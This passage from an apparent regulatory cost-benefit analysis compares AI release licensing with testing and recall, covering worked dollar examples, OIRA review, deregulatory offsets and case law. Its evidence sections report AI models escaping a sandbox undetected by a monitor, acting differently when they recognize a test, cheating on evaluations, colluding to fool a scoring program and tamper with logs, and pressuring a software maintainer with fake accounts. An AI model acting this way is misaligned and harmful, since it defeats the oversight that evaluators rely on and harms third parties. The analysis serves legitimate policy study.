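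The same findings include an experiment in which models tried to leave a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can do. A monitoring program checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI tested a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

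AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Weaker monitoring affects both sides of the comparison, because it lowers the share of dangerous models that a review catches and delays the warnings that a recall depends on.

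There is some evidence that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, which could cause the agency to miss dangers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line that called the task part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days of work, but if a regulator had set the limit at 10%, Fable 5.2 would have passed with that line in the prompt and failed without it.

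OpenAI found the opposite pattern. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. An agency that relied on those tests would wrongly stop too many models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its score, but models scored substantially higher when told the test's true purpose and lower when told a false one.

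The two results are consistent if they depend on whether the model correctly identifies the test's purpose. A model that identifies it looks safer than it is, and one that gets it wrong looks more dangerous than it is. As models get better at identifying the purpose, a licensing agency may wrongly stop fewer models but miss more dangerous ones. Publishing criteria helps developers plan but would also make the purpose easier to identify, so the agency should publish its standards and keep its test scenarios secret.

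An agency could correct for this bias if it knew its size. Anthropic's audit found that in 43% of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no indication of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

The evidence may also be too weak to support any decision. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked at early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The burden of proof under a license would keep such a model off the market until someone did those experiments, whereas the developer could release it under testing and recall.

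Capability tests can lead to another kind of false stop, because a model that finds the answer key may seem to have a dangerous skill it lacks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

Researchers can estimate what share of dangerous models a review catches by planting some. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data, which suggests that a licensing agency would need both. Three successes in four attempts is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. To estimate the rate to within ten percentage points, an agency would need about 90 planted models, and they would have to resemble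 models that are actually dangerous.

The 60% is best understood as an average. Suppose half of the dangerous models help criminals, and reviewers catch 90% of those. The other half deceive their users or developers, and reviewers catch 30%. If reviewers caught only 10% of the deceptive models, the average would be 50% and the benefit $60 billion. So the veto could be valuable even if tests for deception were nearly useless, as long as tests for misuse worked well.

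### Harm before release

The most striking AI incidents of the summer of 2026 happened during tests, when a release license would not yet have applied. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face break-in. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorized message board from July 7 to 13. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in the evaluation. They then worked for days to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

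An evaluation by AISI went wrong in a similar way. Testers gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI 2026). AISI found no real-world harm.

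A release license might slightly increase this kind of risk, because it creates demand for tests of dangerous abilities with the safeguards switched off. Testing and recall would do the same, so the added risk largely cancels out when the two options are compared. An analyst should still subtract it from the total benefit of each.

A training-and-release license could cover these cases if the agency set conditions on internal use when it approved the training run. But a safeguard was missing in July, and approval is only one way to require one. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI says the protections it uses for released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, requiring the same protections during research would have helped without making anyone wait for a license. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*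 now describes separate precautions for research, internal use and public release.

### Foreign and open models

The formula covers only models that need a license, but a criminal abroad could use a model that lacks American approval, such as Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

If criminals can soon get an equally good substitute, the veto only delays them. Suppose that the danger comes entirely from misuse, that a recall would take six months, and that an unlicensed foreign model with the same abilities appears after three. The veto then prevents only the first three months of harm, and the benefit falls from $72 billion to about $36 billion. The delay could also be worth a lot if defenders used it to prepare.

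Substitution matters less when the danger comes from a model's own behavior. If an American model deceives its users and acts without permission, a well-behaved Chinese model doesn't reduce the benefit of stopping it. The benefit might be smaller if American users switched to a Chinese model that also behaved badly.

Stopping a dangerous open-weight release is worth about eight times as much in the example, because the weights can't be recalled. But a veto is also least effective for open-weight models, because substitutes are easiest to find and the agency has no power over most of the developers. It could test foreign open-weight models and publish warnings, but those tests would have familiar problems, including that models can recognize when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models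 went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American models.

### Developers who expect a reviewer

A license can also prevent harm without blocking a model, if developers prepare more carefully because they have to persuade a skeptical official. Suppose this lowers the share of models that are dangerous from 2% to 1.5%. The agency then catches fewer dangerous models, and the direct benefit falls from $72 billion to $54 billion. But the developers' extra care removes $30 billion of expected harm, so the total benefit rises to $84 billion.

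Nobody has measured this effect for AI, but the changes OpenAI and Anthropic made during the government's holds suggest that review prompts extra work. Some of that work would also happen under testing and recall, because a developer that fears a withdrawal order has a reason to prepare.

Developers may also prepare models to pass the test without making them less dangerous. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most tasks in peralice's benchmark, but a closer look suggested that it lied, exaggerated its results and exploited weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. If such preparation lowered the share that reviewers catch from 60% to 40% and left the models as dangerous as before, the benefit would fall to $48 billion.

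An agency could hardly tell from its own record whether developers had become more careful or had only learned to pass. It would catch 0.108 dangerous models a year in the first case and 0.096 in the second, a difference of about one model in 80 years.

### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe

The example implies a 1.2% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe each year without licensing, or about 11% over a decade. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm, and adds, "Experts disagree on the probability of these risks."

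Even people willing to give numbers disagree widely. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, asked about the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median answer was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. The event in the worked example is far smaller and should be more likely, but nobody can derive its probability from these answers.

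Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not use estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate its probability. Forecasters must therefore rely on judgment, and a good record of predicting common events does not show that they can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. Much of this argument also applies to smaller catastrophes that have never happened.

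Others think the evidence already justifies action. Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that regulators should assume the next generation of models might have dangerous abilities, because nobody could reliably predict which models would. In September 2026 ARI and its coalition told the Senate that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". An investigator of the Hugging Face break-in wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last one. None of these statements contains a probability that an analyst could put into the formula. The break-in shows that agents can work together against their developer's wishes, which makes some disaster scenarios more plausible, but it does not show how often such behavior would lead to mass deaths.

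Accounting for uncertainty can raise the estimated benefit. Suppose the dangerous share and the chance of catastrophe could each be one-tenth of the value in the example, the same, or ten times higher, with all three equally likely. The benefit then ranges from $0.7 billion to $7.2 trillion a year, and the average is almost $1 trillion, about 14 times the original estimate. More than 80% of that average comes from the highest combination, which has a one-in-nine chance.

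Supporters of a license can fairly say that this is how insurance works, since people pay for protection against outcomes they don't expect. LawAI asked OMB to clarify that agencies should consider even very unlikely catastrophes. But skeptics can fairly reply that the analyst chose the factor of ten. With a factor of three, the average would be about $150 billion. The average depends too much on an arbitrary choice to justify a decision by itself, and an agency that reported only the average would be hiding that choice.

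If an agency leaves the benefit out, the total treats it as zero, which is also an estimate. A break-even analysis still requires someone to judge whether the result is plausible. The agency can at least separate the inputs that evidence could improve from those it could not. It can count releases, plant flawed models to see how many its reviewers catch, and measure how long developers take to notice incidents. The share of models that are dangerous is harder to estimate, but near misses and canceled launches would give some indication. The chance that a dangerous model leads to a catastrophe would remain mostly a matter of judgment, and the agency should name the people who made that judgment and publish their reasons.

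## The full comparison with numbers

The table below gives the total and incremental effects specified in Circular A-4 for the worked example, whose inputs are all invented. Testing and recall averts half as much harm as a release license, because developers would hold back only half of the dangerous models that the tests catch. Testing and recall delays each release by half a month. The release license costs $40 billion a year in delay and $12 billion in false stops.

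| $ billion a year (illustrative) | Total benefit | Total cost | Net benefit | Added benefit | Added cost | Incremental net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and recall | 36 | 10 | 26 | 36 | 10 | 26 |
| Release license | 72 | 52 | 20 | 36 | 42 | −6 |
| Training-and-release license | 72 + *x* | 72 | *x* | *x* | 20 | *x* − 20 |

The letter *x* stands for the harm that only a training license would prevent, which the example does not estimate.

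The release license has a net benefit of $20 billion a year over the baseline, $6 billion less than testing and recall. Choosing the license instead of testing and recall would cost another $42 billion and avert another $36 billion of expected harm. Disclosure has no row because state laws already require much of it, and the example assumes the rest has no effect. If a federal disclosure rule did have a net benefit, testing and recall would add less than $26 billion beyond disclosure, but the license's net benefit would still be $6 billion lower than that of testing and recall.

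The Circular also calls for effects in physical units. At $14.2 million per statistical life, $72 billion corresponds to about 5,000 deaths a year. That is an average over many years in which the license would prevent no deaths and a rare year in which it would prevent about 700,000. A separate line would list transfers, including about $12.6 million in fees if developers paid for the reviewers.

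In *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, Clark (2025) tells agencies to show each year's effects undiscounted and then convert them to equal yearly amounts at 3% and 7%. In the example, the license does slightly better in the first year because the delay takes two months to build up. Over ten years, it does worse by about $5.6 billion a year at either rate. The discount rate hardly matters because costs and benefits arrive in the same years.

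The date when models become dangerous matters much more. If they became dangerous only in the fifth year, the license's added benefit over the decade would average about $20 billion a year at 3% and $19 billion at 7%, while its added cost would stay close to $42 billion.

### What would reverse the result

The release license has a higher net benefit than testing and recall when:

(1 − *s*) · *B* > *N* · *v* · (*d*₁ − *d*₂) + *F*

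*B* is the license's benefit, and *s* is the share of it that testing and recall would also provide. *N* is the number of releases a year, and *v* is the value each release adds per year. *d*₁ is the delay in years under the license, *d*₂ is the delay in years under testing and recall, and *F* is the cost of false stops. In the example, the left side is half of $72 billion, or $36 billion. The right side is $30 billion for an extra month and a half of delay plus $12 billion for false stops.

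Small changes in several inputs are enough to reverse the result.

| Change to one input ($ billion a year, illustrative) | Testing and recall, net | Release license, net | License minus testing and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 26 | 20 | −6 |
| Chance of catastrophe before recall is 5.8%, not 5% | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Agency can complete 24 reviews a year, not 18 | 26 | 40 | 14 |
| Agency can complete only 13 reviews a year | 26 | −180 | −206 |
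| A rival's model ends the loss from a false stop after a month | 26 | 30 | 4 |
| Each new model is worth $5.6 billion a year, not $20 billion | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| Developers would hold back nine in ten of the dangerous models caught, not half | 55 | 20 | −35 |

The chance of a catastrophe before recall reaches 5.8% if a recall takes seven months instead of six. Nobody can forecast recall times that precisely, so we cannot tell which option is better on this ground alone.

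Capacity is easier to control. At 20 reviews a year instead of 24, the mean wait is a month and a half and the license still leads by $4 billion. The two extra reviews require four more reviewers, who cost $1.4 million a year. More staff might also speed up testing and recall, but eliminating that option's entire delay would raise its net benefit only to $36 billion, below the license's $40 billion at 24 reviews.

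The risk of too little capacity is much larger. Capacity for 18 reviews requires a budget of about $21 million if 61% of it pays for reviewers. CAISI had at most $15 million in fiscal year 2026, which would pay for 13 reviews. At that capacity, the license would do far more harm than good once the backlog had built up.

The value of a new model may be the most important row, because surveys of AI users support a figure nearer $5.6 billion than $20 billion. The license is the best option at any value below about $17 billion. At $5.6 billion, it would still be the best option if the chance of a catastrophe before recall were as low as 1.7%. But the surveys may understate the value, and the assumed $10 trillion loss is no better supported than the $20 billion figure.

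Two other assumptions could weaken the case for the license. Testing and recall stays ahead of the license as long as it averts at least 42% of the harm that the license would. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that developers act on bad test results. The example places the whole $10 trillion loss in the United States. If only 4% of the harm fell on Americans, the license would lose about $49 billion a year in the main total, and testing and recall would lose about $9 billion.

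### Break-even for the training license

A training license adds a second wait. If that wait delays every model by one more month, it costs 12 × $20 billion × 1/12, or $20 billion a year. To break even against a $10 trillion loss, the training license must cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe by a further 0.2 percentage points ($20 billion ÷ $10 trillion). To beat testing and recall as well, it must cut the chance by 0.26 points.

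Those numbers are large relative to the risk left for the training license to remove. In the example, released models have a 1.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year without a rule, and the release license removes 0.72 percentage points of that, leaving 0.48. The training license would have to remove about 42% of what remains. This remaining risk comes from models that reviewers tested and wrongly approved, and an agency is unlikely to identify many of them before training, when it has only forecasts.

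A better argument for the training license is that it could reduce risks the 1.2% leaves out. Thieves might steal a model before release, or a developer's internal use might cause the catastrophe. If those risks came to another 0.5 points a year, the training license would need to remove only a fifth of the combined total. Its supporters would still have to show that a regulator could reduce the risks by that much, and that rules on security and internal use could not do the same without a wait.

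The $20 billion figure also applies only if the extra month shifts the schedule once. If it lengthens every generation of models, the yearly cost reaches $154 billion by the fifth year. The license would then have to cut the risk in that year by 1.5 points, which is more than the entire risk from released models in the example.

### What the table leaves out

The table omits several effects that are at least as large as the $6 billion gap. The sizes below use the example's invented inputs.

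| Omitted effect | Option it favors | Rough size (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers file applications in groups of four | Testing and recall | Three more months of waiting, $60 billion a year |
| Weaker competition slows progress by 1% | Testing and recall | $1.2 billion in the first year, $30 billion over five years |
| An equally capable foreign model appears after three months | Testing and recall | $18 billion a year |
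| People lose the right to sue over an approved model | Testing and recall | No estimate |
| Half of the license review overlaps with the developer's own tests | Release license | $20 billion a year |
| The agency or developers also hold back safe models under testing and recall | Release license | $6 billion a year if half as costly as under the license |
| New models cause ordinary damage, such as fraud | Release license | $8 billion a year if each model adds $4 billion |
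| Developers take more care because they expect a reviewer | Release license | Up to $12 billion a year |

The least fair part of the table is that it counts a $12 billion cost for false stops under the license but none for safe models held back under testing and recall. A developer can misread an alarming test just as a reviewer can, and the agency can withdraw a safe model by mistake. If testing and recall led to half as many such errors as the license, the two options would be equal.

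The last row needs a deduction for what developers would pay engineers to take more care. When a rule works by changing what firms do, Clark wants agencies to count the cost of the new behavior along with its benefit.

The table also counts only the harm a dangerous model does before the agency withdraws it. Both options would allow that withdrawal, and without it the model might stay on the market for years. The table therefore understates both benefits by about the same amount, which affects the totals but not the choice between the two options.

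### Uncertainty above $1 billion a year

Every option in the table has effects far above $1 billion a year, so the agency would have to add a formal analysis of uncertainty. The agency would give each important input a range and a probability for each part of the range. A computer would then draw a value for every input, calculate the net benefit and repeat the process thousands of times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, shows how often an option has a positive net benefit and how bad the worst results are.

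The simplified comparison below varies only two inputs, so it can be done by hand. The entries show how much better or worse the release license does than testing and recall.

| $ billion a year (illustrative) | 13 reviews | 18 reviews | 24 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% chance of catastrophe before recall | −224 | −24 | −4 |
| 5% chance | −206 | −6 | 14 |
| 10% chance | −170 | 30 | 50 |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, the license comes out ahead in three of them. The median result is a loss of $6 billion, but the average is a loss of $60 billion because an understaffed agency is so costly. If Congress guaranteed funding for 24 reviews, the average would become a gain of $20 billion. Congress chooses the budget, so treating it as another random input would obscure the most useful finding.

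The inputs may also depend on each other. An agency without enough reviewers would probably catch fewer dangerous models and recall them more slowly, so a simulation that draws each input independently can underestimate how often extreme results occur.

The same table shows the value of better information. With 18 reviews a year, the license loses $24 billion, loses $6 billion or gains $30 billion, depending on the chance of catastrophe, and the average is zero. An agency that learned that chance before choosing would require the license only in the 10% case, so it would gain $30 billion a third of the time, or $10 billion a year on average. Exercises that measure how fast developers and officials can detect and withdraw a bad model would cost a tiny fraction of that, but they would provide only part of the information the agency needs.

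Agencies often get probabilities from experts when they have no data. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Results from Karger and colleagues suggest that the method may not produce agreement about AI.

When scientific uncertainty is too great to assign probabilities, the Circular allows the agency to present separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is. For example, in one scenario released models might cause no catastrophes, and in another they might be ten times as dangerous as in the main example, with a 12% yearly chance of a catastrophe.

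| $ billion a year (illustrative) | Testing and recall, net | Release license, net |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophic risk | −10 | −52 |
| Ten times the risk in the main example | 350 | 668 |

The agency can still calculate how likely the dangerous scenario must be to justify each option. Testing and recall is worth its cost if the scenario has at least about a 3% chance. The license becomes better than testing and recall only at about 12%. Officials who would never defend an exact probability may be able to say whether they think the chance is above or below each threshold, and the public can see what range of probabilities their decision implies.

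### Review by OIRA

OIRA's guidance directs agencies to choose the approach with the highest net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise. In the main table, testing and recall has the highest net benefits. If Congress required a license, the analysis could still include alternatives that the law does not allow, according to Clark, who was OIRA's acting administrator.

Independent commissions have had to comply fully with the review process since April 21, 2025. OIRA can return a draft to any agency if the analysis is inadequate or does not justify the standard, or if the rule conflicts with the President's priorities. A sound analysis would therefore not be enough under a president who opposed licensing. Developers and advocacy groups can ask to meet with OIRA during the review. OIRA publishes who attended and what documents they submitted, but not the draft.

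A reviewer would look for these errors in particular:

- The agency compares the license only with doing nothing. This reports the $20 billion gain and hides the $6 billion loss. Clark points out that "no action" just restates the baseline, so including it adds no information about alternatives.
- The license gets credit for a stricter safety standard, published criteria or a right of appeal that testing and recall could also provide.
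- The agency uses only a post-statute baseline, which makes a ban that Congress imposed look free.
- The benefits assume thorough reviews and the costs assume quick ones, on a budget that cannot pay for both.
- The analysis takes the probability of a $1 billion incident and multiplies it by a $10 trillion loss.
- A developer's lost sales appear as a cost to society even when its customers bought from a rival.
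- The main total includes harm to people abroad.
- The agency reports an average without saying that one extreme assumption produces most of it.

OIRA also wants agencies to measure the market failure a rule is meant to correct. Here the failure is that a developer can lose no more than its own value, which is well below $10 trillion, so most of the loss would fall on other people. An analyst could estimate what share of a catastrophe's losses developers and their insurers would pay, then check whether developers facing that share would release as many dangerous models as the example assumes.

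### The ten-for-one rule

Executive Order 14192 imposes a separate test based only on costs. Under *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025), an agency must complete ten deregulatory actions for each significant new rule that imposes costs, and the savings must fully offset those costs. The $72 billion benefit of a license would not reduce the required offset.

The relevant cost is much larger than the yearly figure because it includes all future years. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* assumes that a rule lasts forever and discounts its costs at 7%, so dividing a constant yearly cost by 0.07 gives its present value. That is about $743 billion for the license, which costs $52 billion a year, and $143 billion for testing and recall, which cost $10 billion a year. If the rules took effect in 2028, discounting to 2024, as OIRA does, would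 reduce these amounts to about $567 billion and $109 billion.

OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports government-wide savings of $211.8 billion in fiscal year 2025. The license would need almost 2.7 times that amount. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, completed nine deregulatory actions that year but saved nothing. It could ask OMB to transfer credits from another department, but even the Treasury, which reported the largest savings, had only $128.6 billion.

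Many of the reported savings may also not be real. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that none of the Treasury's 118 actions was a rulemaking and that most withdrew outdated tax guidance, some of it about provisions that Congress had repealed years earlier. The Department of Homeland Security's $47.7 billion in reported savings included the repeal of chemical-plant security standards whose legal authority had expired in 2023. Offsetting the cost of a license with such savings would satisfy the order without making anyone better off. The Center could not check the largest claims because OIRA has not published a cost worksheet for each action.

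Clark tells agencies to do their best to put costs such as delay in dollars and, where they cannot, to explain why and ask the public for data. An agency might otherwise describe the cost of delay only in words to shrink the offset.

The exemptions would probably not help much. A binding rule qualifies as a national security rule only if its analysis shows that security is the main direct benefit and OIRA agrees that the agency has good cause to skip public comment. A licensing rule that went through public comment would fail the second condition. A deadline set by Congress would only let the agency find the offsets later. Clark also requires a pre-statute baseline for a rule that carries out a new law, so the agency would have to count costs that Congress imposed.

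These limits bind an agency only if the White House wants them to. Trump's order lets OMB's director exempt whole categories of rules and approve in writing a rule that exceeds an agency's cost limit. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A president could therefore waive the offset to allow a license, or use it to block one even if it had a large net benefit.

### Review by the courts

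Nobody can sue an agency just for violating Circular A-4, but the agency's analysis becomes part of the record that judges examine. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which usually means the agency ignored something important or failed to explain its decision.

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The car-safety regulator had required automatic seat belts or airbags, then dropped the whole requirement when it learned that most carmakers planned to install belts that drivers could easily detach. All nine justices agreed that the regulator should have considered requiring airbags. By the same reasoning, an agency that required a license would have to explain why it rejected testing and recall, and a later administration that repealed the requirement would have to justify the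 repeal. The Court also rejected reasons the regulator first gave during the lawsuit, so an agency could not wait until it was sued to add a missing comparison.

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants. Clark cites the case for a general rule that agencies must weigh costs, but the Court was interpreting the words "appropriate and necessary" in the Clean Air Act. It also said the agency did not need to put every cost and benefit in dollars. A licensing agency could therefore decline to put a number on the chance of a catastrophe, but ignoring the cost of delay would be very risky unless Congress had told it to.

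In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court examined the economics in more depth and struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that helped large shareholders nominate company directors. It found that the commission had described costs and benefits inconsistently and had neither measured some costs nor explained why it could not. The commission had a specific legal duty to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation. If Congress wrote a similar duty into an AI licensing law, courts would probably examine the estimates more closely.

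The same appeals court was more lenient in 2014, reviewing a commission rule on minerals from war zones in central Africa. The court struck down part of the rule on free-speech grounds but accepted the commission's explanation that it could not measure the humanitarian benefits. An AI agency that admits it cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and publishes a break-even analysis instead, may have a better chance in court than one that defends a precise but arbitrary number.

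A court might also find that an agency ignored an important part of the problem if it left the informal holds of 2026 out of the baseline. Presenting both baselines would reduce this risk.

A successful lawsuit could disrupt the industry more than the rule itself. If Congress had banned releases without agency approval and a court set aside the agency's approval procedure, no developer could lawfully release a covered model until the agency wrote a new one. Courts sometimes leave a defective rule in force while the agency corrects it, and developers who had sued to overturn the rule might ask the court to do that.
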